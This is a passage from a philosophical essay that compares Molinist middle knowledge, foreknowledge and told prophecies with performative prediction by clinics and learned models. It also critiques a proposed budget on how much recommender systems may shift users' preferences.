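The measure has other problems. Because it compares averages, it can miss a large effect. If a news service were equally likely to push an undecided voter to the far left or the far right, her expected position would not change and Δ would be zero. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing all the ways a person's preferences might develop, which would detect this effect. The budget also counts how long a change lasts. A pupil whose interest rises by 0.1 in the first month and stays there uses up 1.2 over a year,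 even if the tutor did nothing further to change it. And although Kanwal and Tran present δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, their formula limits the size of the gap at any moment, so a slow change eventually exceeds the limit too.

Besides the budget, they require that people, judging by their final preferences, not reject what has happened to them. The pupil who has come to enjoy mathematics would meet this constraint, but so would Bob after his conversion. A further constraint forbids a system to increase the factual errors that people's preferences rest on. It would probably protect Bob, since conspiracy theories are mostly false, but not someone whom a system had led to enjoy gambling by giving him accurate information about every race.

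The measured shift therefore depends mostly on the choice of baseline, which the proposal leaves open. Kanwal and Tran say that the choice depends on culture and context. They also concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline where people's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, as in addiction. If nobody else chooses the baseline, the company that runs the system presumably will, and it could pick the system's previous version. If each yearly release moved people's tastes by 0.05 compared with the one before, every release could stay within a strict limit, but in ten years tastes would have moved by 0.5.

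Whoever chooses the baseline must also find out what people would have wanted under it, which nobody observes directly. The clinic has the same problem with forecasts it has never made, but here the unknown is a preference, which the system has to infer from behaviour it also influences. An experiment can supply part of the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 American elections, in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. But they still lived among people who used Facebook, and most had presumably used it for years themselves, so the study can't show what they would have wanted if Facebook had never existed.

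## What the Molinist God knows before deciding, compared with a learned model

In 1588, Luis de Molina argued that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation, and uses this knowledge when deciding whom to create and which situations to put them in. This knowledge would include what people would have chosen if Facebook had never existed, which no experiment can show. *Revealing the counterfactuals* (Moravec, 2021) quotes Molina as saying that God foresees what creatures would choose "on any hypothesis and in any turn of events among things".

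Molina wanted to reconcile the belief that God plans the whole of history with the belief that people have what philosophers now call libertarian freedom. A person with this freedom could choose either of two alternatives, and nothing beforehand causally determines which. (On the rival, compatibilist view, a free act can have causes that determine it, as long as the person does what she wants.) If nothing determines what people will do, a God who creates them seems to be gambling on their choices. Molina's answer was that God knows, before creating anyone, what each person he could create would freely choose.

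### Three stages of knowledge

In Genesis, a serpent tempts Eve and she eats the forbidden fruit. Climenhaga and Rubio (2021), in *Molinism*, ask what she would have done if a toad had tempted her instead. Suppose she would have refused. Molina's followers, the Molinists, divide God's knowledge into three stages.

- Natural knowledge covers everything that could not have been otherwise, including what is possible. God knows that one plus one is two, and that Eve could eat or refuse whichever animal tempted her.
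- Middle knowledge covers what free creatures would do. God knows that Eve would freely eat if the serpent tempted her, and freely refuse if the toad did.
- Free knowledge covers what follows from God's own decision. Having decided to create Eve and let the serpent tempt her, God knows that she will eat.

Philosophers call the statements in the second stage counterfactuals of freedom, even when the "if" part comes true, as it does with the serpent. The stages are ordered by explanation, not time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* compares this to arithmetic. To know that one plus one is two, God must grasp what the numbers mean, but there was never a time when God didn't know it. The first two stages are prevolitional, meaning that they come before any decision of God's will and that God doesn't settle their contents. Bergmann's *Modest Molinism* (2024) calls the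 counterfactuals "the hand that God was dealt".

Middle knowledge has to be about contingent truths, which could have been false. As Adams (1991) explains in *An Anti-Molinist Argument*, if it were necessarily true that Eve would eat when the serpent tempted her, the temptation would leave her no alternative, so she would not eat freely.

Middle knowledge also has to be prevolitional, meaning that God has it before deciding what to create. If God decided what Eve would do when the serpent tempted her, the choice would be God's and not hers. And God can use a counterfactual to make a plan only if its truth doesn't depend on the plan. On the Molinist view, only counterfactuals of freedom are both contingent and outside God's control. The truths of arithmetic are outside God's control too, but they are necessary, while the colour of the sky is contingent but chosen by God. Philosophers disagree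 about what could make counterfactuals of freedom true before anyone exists. Adams suspects that nothing could, Bergmann treats them as brute facts, and *Explaining counterfactuals of freedom* (2013) argues that they can have an explanation if free actions can.

The "if" part of a counterfactual has to describe a person's complete circumstances. Oppy and Saward, in *Molinism and divine prophecy of free actions*, follow the Molinist Thomas Flint in defining these as all the causal factors that bear on what the person does, including everything that any agent has done beforehand. Koons (2022), in *Some Puzzles About Molinist Conditionals*, explains that a partial description would not be safe to plan by, because one more detail can change what the person would do. Perhaps Eve would eat if the serpent tempted her, but not if Adam were there arguing against it. A God who relied on the shorter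 description and then put Adam in the garden would wrongly expect Eve to eat.

### Why foreknowledge comes too late

Suppose God had no middle knowledge but could see the whole actual future, which philosophers call simple foreknowledge. God would then know that Eve will eat. But she eats only because God has created her and let the serpent into the garden, so God can't use this knowledge to decide whether to do either. God also wouldn't know what she would have done if the toad had tempted her. Fischer (2009), in *More on Molinism*, says that people's future free behaviour would simply be "given to Him".

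Climenhaga and Rubio draw the order of explanation as a graph. Arrows run from God's decision to Eve's circumstances, from her circumstances to her act, and from her act to God's knowledge of it. If another arrow ran from this knowledge back to the decision, Eve's act would help to explain itself. Foreknowledge of one act might still help God arrange other things, such as what happens to Eve afterwards, but philosophers disagree about how useful it would be.

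With simple foreknowledge, the clinic would know that 60 per cent of next year's patients will attend after hearing whatever forecast it is going to give them. It would have perfect data from a single deployment, but that is the deployment it is still trying to choose.

Middle knowledge avoids this because it doesn't depend on what God decides. But it doesn't solve an older problem about foreknowledge, which is how Eve could have been free to refuse if God had always believed that she would eat. Fischer argues that Molinism explains how God could plan a world of free people but only assumes that the older problem has some other solution.

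### The worlds that remain

A possible world is a complete way things could be. By natural knowledge alone, God knows of four kinds of possible world in which one of the two animals tempts Eve, since she may eat or refuse with either animal. Given the two counterfactuals, God can bring about only two of these kinds, one in which the serpent tempts her and she eats, and one in which the toad tempts her and she refuses. A world in which she resists the serpent is possible, since she is free to resist, but God can't bring it about. Worlds compatible with the counterfactuals are called feasible, a term that *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument* (Rubio, 2024) takes from Alvin Plantinga.

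God gets Eve to refuse without causing her refusal, by sending the toad and leaving the choice to her. Molinists call this weak actualisation. Strong actualisation is causing something directly, as God does when creating the toad.

The clinic's choices have the same structure. We can imagine any forecast with any attendance rate, but patients respond by the rule 0.3 + 0.5p, so the clinic can have only the combinations on that line. No forecast produces full attendance. Bergmann makes a similar point about God's "full providential control" of free actions, which means that God can bring about any free action that somebody would perform in some circumstances they could be in, but not every possible free action.

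How much choice this leaves God depends on which counterfactuals are true. Adams reports that Francisco Suárez, writing after Molina, was convinced that God could obtain almost any free act he wanted. Plantinga thinks God might be unable to obtain the most desirable patterns of free action, which would help explain why a good God's world contains evil.

Rubio also asks what would happen if very few worlds were feasible. Suppose that each possible person's whole life followed from the mere fact that God had created them. If Smith's life included a conversation with Jones, God would have to create both or neither, and the same would apply to everyone else Jones talked to. God could then choose only among a few large groups of people. Rubio pictures possible worlds as points on a plane, with similar worlds close together, and suggests that God's control depends on how much of the plane is feasible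 and how widely the feasible points are spread. Performative power similarly measures how far a firm could move people from where they are now.

People could also be too easy for God to control. Koons discusses Dean Zimmerman's worry about "voodoo" conditionals, in which a person's choice varies with some tiny event that has no causal connection to her. Perhaps Eve would eat if a pebble on a distant planet lay on its left side, and refuse if it lay on its right. If enough conditionals were like this, God could get people to do almost anything by arranging such events, and it would be hard to call those people free. Molinism therefore needs people's responses to leave God some control but not too much, and according to Molinism, God cannot determine whether they do.

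Even with a full set of counterfactuals, God might not be able to plan everything. In a simplified version of one of Koons's examples, two people choose at the same moment, and each would act if the other acted and refrain if the other refrained. Both might act, or neither might. God can put them in this situation but can't pick the outcome, because each person's circumstances include the other's choice. Depositors at a shaky bank are in a similar position, since calm and panic are both self-sustaining. To keep God's plan complete, Molinists have to rule out such circular dependence, perhaps by counting only earlier events, or only the causes of the choice, as circumstances.

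### Every response, or only the responses so far

Adams remarks that a ruler who knew how every possible person would respond to every combination of incentives could probably become emperor of the world without being omnipotent. A learned model provides a much poorer version of this knowledge. The comparison is an analogy, since these philosophers are writing about God, and it doesn't depend on Molina being right. It is useful because an engineer would need middle knowledge to choose a model without experimenting on people or making assumptions about them.

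In performative prediction terms, middle knowledge resembles knowing the whole distribution map D(θ) before choosing θ. A clinic with this knowledge could choose the optimal model by any standard before speaking to a patient. It could see that announcing 1 would minimize its error, or it could instead pick the forecast with the best results for patients.

A clinic that retrains its model sees only D(θₜ), the data its latest forecast produced. In this respect its knowledge is closer to simple foreknowledge, since both cover only what actually happens. The clinic has one advantage over a God with only foreknowledge, because its records are about the past and it can use them for its next decision if people keep responding as they did.

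The engineer can get closer to middle knowledge by randomising forecasts, or by fitting a theory of how people behave. Either way, she can learn only from responses that people have actually made. If she wants to know how patients react to being told that they will certainly not attend, she has to tell some patients this, and some of them may miss treatment. Molina's God knows without trials how anyone would act in any situation, including people who will never exist and situations that will never arise.

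God's knowledge also can't be misspecified. The engineer's straight line failed at a forecast of 1 because she had assumed it would hold outside the range she had tried. On Molina's view, each counterfactual is a separate truth, and God knows all of them infallibly without extending a formula from some cases to others.

### Rates and individuals

Even if the clinic knew its response function perfectly, it would know less than Molina's God, because a response function gives rates rather than what each patient would do. Suppose the clinic has 100 patients and is choosing between forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6. It knows that 40 would attend after hearing 0.2, and 60 after hearing 0.6. The 40 might all be among the 60, in which case choosing the higher forecast would add 20 attendees and lose none. Or they might be exactly the 40 who would stay away after hearing 0.6, in which case it would add 60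 and lose 40.

A randomised trial gives the same two attendance rates in both cases, since each patient hears only one of the forecasts. But a clinic with middle knowledge could give each patient whichever forecast would lead them to attend. In the first case 60 patients would still attend, and in the second all 100 would.

If the clinic gives the same patient both forecasts on different days, her circumstances will have changed by the second day because she has already heard one of them. If she has libertarian freedom, she could choose differently even in exactly the same circumstances. Zimmerman used this point against Molinism, in an argument that Koons retells. If a person faces the same complete circumstances 1,000 times and a single counterfactual covers them all, God can predict that she will make the same choice every time, which is not what one would expect of 1,000 undetermined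 choices.

A Molinist can reply that each counterfactual is about one particular act, so the 1,000 occasions have 1,000 counterfactuals, which may differ from one another. Koons thinks this reply makes voodoo conditionals harder to exclude. It would also mean that a learner could never acquire middle knowledge, because learning from data means treating new cases as similar to old ones, and no earlier case, however similar, would settle the next one.

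For the same reason, a learned model's best forecast about a free person may always be a probability. Even when the clinic's forecast of 0.6 is correct, the clinic doesn't know which patients will attend. Someone with middle knowledge who made private predictions would have no error at all. (Telling patients what they would do is another matter, because hearing it changes their circumstances.)

### People who change

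Change in people isn't a difference between the two kinds of knowledge, because complete circumstances include everything that anyone, God included, has done beforehand. A patient who has heard encouraging forecasts for a year is in different circumstances from a new patient, so a different counterfactual applies to her. The clinic's patients form habits and recommendation services alter their users' tastes, so yesterday's response function may not hold tomorrow. The counterfactuals God knows remain true through such changes, so he doesn't have to assume that people stay the same.

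A learned model can also take history into account, as the transition map of Brown and colleagues does, but the engineer lacks observations. Suppose that a clinic gives a patient one of two forecasts at each of ten appointments. If her circumstances at each appointment consist of that day's forecast and all the earlier ones, there are 2,046 possible sets of circumstances. God knows what she would do in all of them, while the clinic sees what she does in ten and has to estimate the rest from other people.

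### Can a counterfactual guide the decision that creates its circumstances?

The definition of complete circumstances creates a problem for Molinism itself. If Eve's circumstances include everything that any agent has done beforehand, they include God's decision to create her and admit the serpent. God made this decision partly because Eve would eat if the serpent tempted her. Oppy and Saward argue that no possible world then contains both these circumstances and Eve refusing, because if God acted on the truth that she would eat, she eats.

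So the counterfactual is necessary. It would then belong to natural knowledge, and Eve's eating would not be free. There also seems to be a circle, because God has to consult the counterfactual before deciding, but the circumstances it describes aren't complete until God has decided.

The natural reply is to leave God's reasons out of the circumstances. According to Koons, Molinists deny that the truth of a counterfactual, or God's knowledge of it, is causally relevant to what a person does. That seems reasonable. A patient's choice may depend on the forecast she hears, but not on the engineer's reasons for choosing that forecast, unless somebody tells her. Likewise, Eve's choice may depend on what the serpent says, but not on God's reasons for letting it in. Oppy and Saward accept a version of this reply for the sake of argument, and count only the counterfactuals that are contingent before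 God decides.

Oppy and Saward are not convinced that the distinction between direct and indirect causing preserves the agent's freedom. Flint illustrates the distinction with Henry II, who asked whether no one would rid him of a turbulent priest, after which four knights murdered Thomas Becket. Henry caused his own words directly and the death only indirectly. Oppy and Saward reply that he caused the death indirectly because the knights were causally independent of him, and nothing in creation is independent of God in that way.

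Adams developed his argument from one that William Hasker had published in the 1980s, and it does not require a definition of complete circumstances. The argument, applied to Eve, is as follows, with "before" referring to the order of explanation.

1. The truth that Eve would eat if the serpent tempted her comes before God's decision to create her.
2. God's decision to create her comes before her existence.
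3. Her existence comes before all her choices.
4. Therefore the truth that she would eat comes before her choice to eat.
5. This truth is inconsistent with her refusing in those circumstances.
6. If she eats freely, nothing that is inconsistent with her refusing comes before her choice.
7. Therefore she doesn't eat freely.

The argument doesn't threaten simple foreknowledge, because there the act explains what God knows. Climenhaga and Rubio conclude that God's knowing what Eve will do doesn't threaten her freedom unless that knowledge helps explain what she does. This distinction resembles the one between private and public predictions. Middle knowledge is like a public prediction, because its only use to God is to guide his own actions.

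### Molinist replies

Hasker's own version says that Eve doesn't make the counterfactual true, since it would have been true even if she had never met a serpent. He argues that if she has no power over such truths, she can't make the opposite counterfactual true either, and so she can't refuse. Merricks (2011) replies in *Truth and Molinism* that Eve does make the counterfactual true, since a statement is true because things are as it describes them. When the serpent tempts her and she freely eats, she brings it about that she eats in those circumstances, and the counterfactual is true because of that.

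Merricks adds that Hasker's premises would cause trouble even for people with no interest in Molina. Suppose Smith was offered a bribe in Chicago and took it. We seem to know that he would take the bribe if offered it, because he did. But that conditional is a counterfactual of freedom, and Hasker's reasoning would show that Smith didn't take the bribe freely.

Merricks's reply works better against Hasker than against Adams. If the counterfactual becomes true only through Eve's act, it seems to become true too late for God to use it in deciding whether to create her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a separate objection, that such truths are "not true soon enough". If the counterfactual is true early enough, Eve's act must help explain it, even though it helped explain her existence. A Molinist could accept this loop. Adams finds it implausible but doesn't claim to have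 proved it impossible.

The philosopher William Lane Craig objects that "before" changes its meaning between the steps. God's decision causes Eve to exist, whereas a counterfactual doesn't cause anything, so the steps can't form a chain. Climenhaga and Rubio answer with an example. A friend bets a dollar that he can pick eight people who were all born on different days of the week. He loses because there are only seven days, and he pays. The mathematical fact explains why he lost, and losing caused him to pay, so the mathematics helps explain the payment without causing anything. If a chain of explanation can mix causal and non-causal links here, it can presumably do so in Eve's case.

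Flint attacks step 6 instead. Suppose God has set up a mechanism that will make Cuthbert buy an iguana if he doesn't decide to buy one himself. Cuthbert decides to buy one, so the mechanism never operates. He would have bought an iguana either way, but he seems to have bought it freely. Wes Morriston, in *Explanatory Priority and the Counterfactuals of Freedom* (2001), finds Flint's response to Adams inadequate but thinks Molinists have a better one. Climenhaga and Rubio accept that Cuthbert acts freely and revise the step. On their version, an act isn't free if some set of facts fully explains both the act and everything the person does that influences it. Nothing fully explains Cuthbert's decision, so the revised step allows that he bought the iguana freely. It still implies that Eve never acts freely, because God's decision and the counterfactuals, together with anything that helps explain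 both them and her actions, fully explain everything she does.

Many Molinists rely on what they call counterfactual power. They say Eve could have refused the serpent, and if she had, a different counterfactual would have been true and God would have known that one instead. She wouldn't have changed the past, because the past would have been different all along. Koons sees a difficulty if God would have kept the serpent out had Eve been going to refuse. In that case, she can face the serpent and refuse it only if she also has power over what God would do. But if she has that power, Koons argues, God should have the same kind of power over what she would do, and her choices would no longer be out of God's control.

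Koons, who rejects Molinism, suggests a reply its defenders could make. They could say that Eve is able to act against the counterfactual that is true of her, although God is certain that nobody in the actual world ever does. Eve could then really have refused, and God's plans could have failed, although they never do. But this reply requires an odd logic, in which it could be true that Eve would eat if the serpent tempted her, and true that the serpent tempted her, and yet false that she ate.

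Climenhaga and Rubio's version of the argument seems hard to reject for anyone who wants both libertarian freedom and a plan that cannot fail. A Molinist could escape it by giving up libertarian freedom, but would then have less reason to insist that the counterfactuals are contingent and outside God's control.

The clinic's knowledge raises no such difficulty. Its estimates come from what earlier patients did, so those patients' choices explain the records, and the records explain the next forecast. If the next patient hears 0.6 and stays at home, her choice is consistent with everything in the records.

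## Prophecies told to the people they concern

Eve never hears what God expects her to do, but in the Gospels Jesus tells his disciple Peter that Peter will deny him three times before the cock crows. Peter does so that night. When the cock crows, he remembers what Jesus said and weeps.

Christians believe that Jesus is God, so philosophers usually treat his prediction that Peter would deny him as God telling a person in advance what that person will freely do. The denial has to be free. Thomas Flint argues in *Prophecy, Freedom and Middle Knowledge* (1992) that if somebody had caused Peter to utter the words, it would be misleading to say that Peter had denied Jesus. God therefore can't force the prophecy to come true, but he has to be certain of it before he speaks.

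Announcing the prediction makes the problem of foreknowledge and freedom harder, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prophecy*, because the words become part of the past as soon as Jesus says them. Ockhamists, who follow the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, reply that Peter could still have stayed loyal, and that if he had, Jesus would not have made the prophecy. In Edward Wierenga's version, Jesus would not have meant his words as a prophecy if Peter had stayed loyal. Alfred Freddoso objects that Ockhamists must accept either that God can undo the causal history of the world or that prophecies might be deceptive or mistaken.

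Even if Peter is free, there is a separate question about how God could decide what to tell him.

### A conditional that is true of everyone

Pruss (2007), in *Prophecy Without Middle Knowledge*, compares God's decision with deciding whether to take an aspirin. You need to know whether your headache would go away if you took the aspirin, and whether it would if you didn't. Knowing only that it will go away doesn't help. Similarly, God needs to know what Peter would do if he heard the prophecy.

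Simple foreknowledge leads to the same kind of circle here as it did with Eve. Peter's denial would help explain the prophecy, and the prophecy would help explain his state of mind when he makes the denial.

Middle knowledge seems to be just what God needs, since it includes what Peter would do in any circumstances. The relevant conditional is "If God told Peter that he would deny Jesus, Peter would deny Jesus." But there is a problem with it:

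1. God can't say anything false.
2. So Peter denies Jesus in every possible situation in which God says that he will.
3. The conditional is therefore true whatever Peter is like.
4. By the same reasoning, if God told Peter that he would stay loyal, Peter would stay loyal.
5. Since both conditionals are true, neither gives God a reason to make one prophecy instead of the other.

A similar pair is true of the disciple Andrew and of everyone else. Anyone who knows that God never errs can work them out without knowing anything about Peter. They are also necessary truths, so they belong to God's natural knowledge, not his middle knowledge.

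Pruss illustrates the problem by imagining Saint Paul deciding whether to write that divorce is wrong. Paul knows that God is inspiring him and that whatever he writes will be true. If he wrote that divorce was wrong, it would be wrong, and if he wrote that it was acceptable, it would be acceptable. Knowing this doesn't help him decide what to write, so he has to think about divorce itself. God likewise needs a reason that has to do with Peter.

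### Flint's harmonious conditionals

Flint tried to solve this problem. One approach starts with what Peter would do if God said nothing. Suppose he would deny Jesus. He would also deny Jesus if God prophesied it, since God can't be wrong. So he would deny Jesus either way, and it seems God can safely speak.

Pruss objects that hearing the prophecy might change Peter. Without it, perhaps he would deny Jesus only because he is too proud to recognise his own weakness. The prophecy would make him aware of that weakness, and he might then stay loyal. So a prediction that would be correct if kept private may be wrong once Peter hears it.

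In his fuller solution, Flint therefore considers what Peter would do if he wrongly believed that God had foretold his denial. Peter might have misheard Jesus, hallucinated or been tricked by a demon. In these cases God hasn't spoken, so nothing guarantees that Peter will deny Jesus, and God's middle knowledge can include what Peter would do. Flint calls the conditionals about these cases harmonious if they are all true or all false (Corabi and Germino, 2013, *Prophecy, Foreknowledge, and Middle Knowledge*).

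Suppose they are all true, so that Peter would deny Jesus whatever the source of his mistaken belief. God then adds the trivial conditional for the remaining case, in which the belief is correct. He concludes that Peter would deny Jesus if Peter held the belief for any reason, so he can make the prophecy. If the conditionals aren't harmonious, God doesn't make it. Flint thinks that harmony is contingent, so God needs some luck. Pruss doesn't consider this a serious limitation, because the main monotheistic religions claim few precise prophecies of free acts.

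His objection is that Flint still has no information about the case that matters. Imagine that Jesus wants to smile kindly at Peter if and only if Peter will deny him, so that Peter will remember the smile and repent. Unlike a prophecy, a smile doesn't guarantee the denial. Suppose Jesus knows that Peter would deny him after hallucinating such a smile. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that Peter would also deny him after a real one, because on Flint's view the real smile is a separate case with its own conditional, which Jesus would also need to know. The same gap exists for the prophecy, and Flint fills it only with the trivial conditional, which is true of everyone.

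### Differences that the hearer can't detect

Pruss thinks Flint's solution can be repaired. Suppose Bob drinks a cup of coffee at the house of his mortal enemy. Fred tells him this was foolish, because the coffee might have contained a poison he couldn't taste. Bob answers that if it had, he wouldn't have drunk it. Nobody would believe him, since he couldn't have known about the poison.

Pruss takes this to show that we accept a principle of relevant similarity, according to which a person would do the same thing in two situations that differ only in ways that don't affect their state of mind, conscious or unconscious. Peter couldn't distinguish a real prophecy from a perfect hallucination of one. So if he would deny Jesus after the hallucination, he would also deny him after the real prophecy, and God has a reason to believe this that doesn't depend on his own infallibility.

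The principle has to be more than a coincidence. If Peter merely happened to respond the same way to every false prophecy, that wouldn't show how he would respond to a true one. Pruss thinks the principle is probably a necessary truth, since no observation could support it. We can't, for example, rewind time to see whether Bob would drink the poisoned coffee. Pruss suggests that the principle follows from what it means to choose for a reason, because someone who acted on certain reasons would have acted the same way in any situation that gave them the same reasons. Corabi and Germino add that Flint himself could adopt such a principle if he didn't mean harmony to be purely accidental.

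But once God has the principle, Pruss argues, he may not need middle knowledge at all. He describes a case in which simple foreknowledge would be enough, with the steps in order of explanation:

1. Peter has a brain malfunction that will make him hallucinate the prophecy unless God intervenes.
2. God decides that Peter will seem to hear the prophecy, through either the hallucination or a real prophecy.
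3. God foreknows that Peter, having seemed to hear it, will deny Jesus.
4. From the similarity principle, God infers that Peter would deny Jesus after a real prophecy.
5. God makes the prophecy.

Pruss admits that such cases would be rare. For the Gospel story, he proposes a broader principle that also covers words a person has forgotten. Matthew writes that Peter remembered what Jesus had said after the cock crowed, which implies that Peter had forgotten it when he denied Jesus. If the words also hadn't affected Peter's character or earlier choices, he would have been in the same state of mind without them. God could then foresee the denial and announce it, knowing that the announcement would make no difference.

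This works only for prophecies that don't influence the act they foretell. Peter hears the prediction, but he would act the same way whatever it said. Pruss concedes that the hardest case for him would be a prophecy that was one of the hearer's reasons for acting.

### Objections to using foreknowledge alone

Corabi and Germino think the procedure fails at its third step. An ordinary person can know that either Bob or Mike stole some money without knowing which, but an omniscient God can't know that Peter heard either a real or a hallucinated prophecy without knowing which it was. There is also no denial to foresee until something has caused Peter to seem to hear the prophecy. If God caused it by speaking, he spoke before he knew what Peter would do. If a hallucination caused it, God can't go back and replace the hallucination with a real prophecy.

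They also argue that someone who rejects middle knowledge isn't entitled to use the similarity principle. Suppose Peter hallucinates the prophecy and denies Jesus, and we ask what he would have done after a real one. Two possible worlds with a real prophecy could be identical until he chooses, with Peter denying Jesus in only one of them. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, the answer depends on which of these worlds is closer to the actual one, counting only what happens before the choice. Since the two worlds don't differ before then, one can be closer only as a brute fact. If God can know brute facts like this, it seems arbitrary to deny that he has middle knowledge.

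Their objection to the third step seems stronger than the other objection, which depends on not counting what Peter actually chose. Pruss and Adams both think an actual choice can help make such a conditional true, and most people's reaction to Bob suggests they agree. It seems that Bob would have drunk the poisoned coffee partly because he drank the coffee he was given.

In *Why Simple Foreknowledge Is Still Useless*, Hasker (2009) doubts the similarity principle because a difference in someone's brain might affect her decision even if she can't detect it. Jesus's words must have left some trace in Peter's brain, because he recalled them moments after the third denial. Hasker also argues that the explanation becomes circular again. The event explains the prophecy because God foresees the whole event, including Peter's state at the time. But the prophecy helped to produce that state, so it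 also partly explains the event.

According to Corabi and Germino, a Molinist can use the similarity principle without these problems, since God knows, before deciding anything, how Peter would respond. But they think the principle might commit her to more than she wants. If one person must act the same way in two situations that he can't tell apart, perhaps two people who are exactly alike must also act the same way. If a man named Curley accepts a bribe, for example, an exact double of him would have to accept it too. Corabi and Germino expect this to make Molinists "a little squeamish", and it probably should. On the libertarian view, nothing beforehand settles what Curley does, so it is hard to see why his double couldn't do something else.

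### Could God make everyone good by prophesying it?

Oppy and Saward use the trivial conditionals to argue against Molinism. God knows that if he prophesied that a person would freely do a good act, the person would freely do it. Before creating anything, he could therefore plan to make such a prophecy about every free choice anyone will face. Everyone would then always freely choose the good. Other things being equal, this world would be better than one containing evil, so Oppy and Saward ask why God didn't create it.

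A Molinist would normally answer that God doesn't choose which counterfactuals are true, and that they may rule out a world in which everyone is good. Oppy and Saward reply that no counterfactual could rule this one out. Perhaps Peter would deny Jesus if God said nothing, but if God has prophesied that Peter will be loyal, the complete circumstances are different, and in them Peter is certain to be loyal.

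Oppy and Saward consider several replies a Molinist could make. She could say that God can't prophesy free acts, but many Christians believe that he did so in Peter's case. She could also say that people wouldn't be free if God prophesied everything they did. Against this, Oppy and Saward imagine that God creates an angel, tells it everything that will happen in the rest of creation, destroys it, and then creates the rest. The people he creates seem no less free than they would have been without the angel.

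Another reply is that God can't prophesy Peter's loyalty unless he already knows, by middle knowledge, that Peter would be loyal. Oppy and Saward reject this. They say that if the circumstances include the prophecy, Peter's loyalty follows from God's natural knowledge, which middle knowledge can't contradict.

Their own example of the angel shows that this reply deserves more credit. Suppose God tells the angel that Peter will be loyal. It follows that Peter will be loyal, just as surely as if God had told Peter directly. But Peter never hears the prophecy, and the angel no longer exists, so the prophecy can't have made him loyal. The conditional "if God says Peter will be loyal, Peter will be loyal" is true because God wouldn't have said so unless it was going to happen. It limits what God can say and gives God no power over Peter.

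In 2007, before Oppy and Saward published their argument, Pruss made the general point that a conditional can be true without being useful for bringing something about. For example, if Peter freely denied Jesus, he would freely deny someone who loved him. God can't use this conditional to bring about that denial, because he can't make Peter deny Jesus freely. It seems that God also can't bring it about on his own that he has truly prophesied Peter's loyalty, since that depends partly on Peter.

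Oppy and Saward's argument still shows that Molinists need to explain which prophecies God is able to make. To do this, they have to describe what Peter hears and believes without assuming that it is true, as Flint does when he discusses mistaken beliefs. They can't include in Peter's circumstances the fact that the prophecy came from a God who never errs. Oppy and Saward don't expect to convert anyone who has withstood the older objections to Molinism. They hope only to make the objections as a whole a little harder to answer.

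### Hearers who defy the prophecy

Suppose we describe Peter's circumstances in Flint's way, by what he believes God has told him, and assume that the source of the belief makes no difference. There are then four ways he might respond:

| Kind of hearer | If he believes God said he will deny Jesus | If he believes God said he will stay loyal | What God could truthfully prophesy to him |
|---|---|---|---|
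| Firmly disloyal | Denies him | Denies him | Denial |
| Firmly loyal | Stays loyal | Stays loyal | Loyalty |
| Suggestible | Denies him | Stays loyal | Either |
| Contrary | Stays loyal | Denies him | Neither |

God could make a suggestible Peter loyal just by telling him he will be. Prophecy could therefore make everyone good if, for every choice, each person were either suggestible or firmly good. But according to Molinism, God doesn't decide how people would respond, so he can't make this true.

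If Peter always did the opposite of what was prophesied to him, he would be like Ismael's box, which always flashes the light that nobody predicted. God could know exactly how Peter would respond to each prophecy and still have no true one to give him. God could also know what Peter would do if he heard no prophecy, and could act on that knowledge as long as Peter didn't find out.

Moravec argues that stubborn people, who knowingly refuse a plan someone has revealed to them, create a new problem for Molinism. He thinks philosophers have overlooked it because they concentrate on cases like Peter's denial of Jesus, which are unusual in three ways. Jesus tells Peter what Peter will do, but not the counterfactual about what he would do in those circumstances. The prophecy plays no causal role in the immediate circumstances of the denial. And Peter isn't trying to defeat God's plan, but a God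 who wanted to reveal his plans more widely would have to deal with people who were trying to defeat them.

He could say something less definite. The philosophers Eleonore Stump and Norman Kretzmann point out that most prophecies are vague or conditional, which leaves people different ways of fulfilling them. In the Book of Jeremiah, for example, God warns that he will destroy a nation unless it changes its ways. If the nation changes and survives, the warning was still true. A school avoids the problem in much the same way when it forecasts a student's chance of graduating both with and without a tutor.

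### Forecasters who can be wrong

Some theologians think of God as a forecaster who has to rely on evidence. Open theists such as Hasker deny that God knows future free acts with certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hasker thinks Jesus could have based his prediction about Peter on trends and tendencies. Flint replies that a free act described in such detail would be too improbable for God to predict this way.

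The philosophers in this debate don't compare prophecies with the forecasts of a clinic or a machine-learning system, so the comparison is only an analogy. The most important difference is that a clinic can be wrong. "If the clinic announced 0.9, 90 per cent of patients would attend" is false in the original clinic, where only 75 per cent would, so it is not trivially true. The clinic can find this out by announcing 0.9 and counting who comes.

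In a randomised trial, the random announcement corresponds to Peter's mistaken belief. Suppose a coin toss determines that a patient will hear a forecast of 0.9. She mistakenly thinks that the clinic has considered her case and expects her to attend. Any effect on what she does next comes from hearing the forecast, not from the clinic's opinion of her. A God without middle knowledge might not be allowed to run such trials because, as Pruss notes, God's righteousness may forbid him to cause hallucinations of prophecies that could be false.

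The clinic also needs something like Pruss's similarity principle, because it wants to use patients' responses to random forecasts in the trial to predict how they will respond to sincere ones. This is reasonable if patients can't tell the two apart, but it may not be if they can. Suppose the clinic tells everyone about the coin toss, and half the patients decide to ignore their forecasts. The results then suggest that the correct forecast is 0.4 instead of 0.6. When the trial is over and patients believe the clinic again, it announces 0.4, but half of them attend.

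The clinic can make this mistake and then correct it, but a God whose every prophecy must be true could never make it. The clinic also needs patients to respond about the same way to random and sincere forecasts only on average, which it can check once it starts making sincere forecasts.

If a patient always does the opposite of the forecast she hears, the clinic can't give her a correct yes-or-no forecast either. But it can leave some patients like her out of the trial and count how many come, to estimate how often such patients attend when they hear no forecast. It can use that estimate to decide how many doctors it needs, as long as it doesn't tell the patients what it is.
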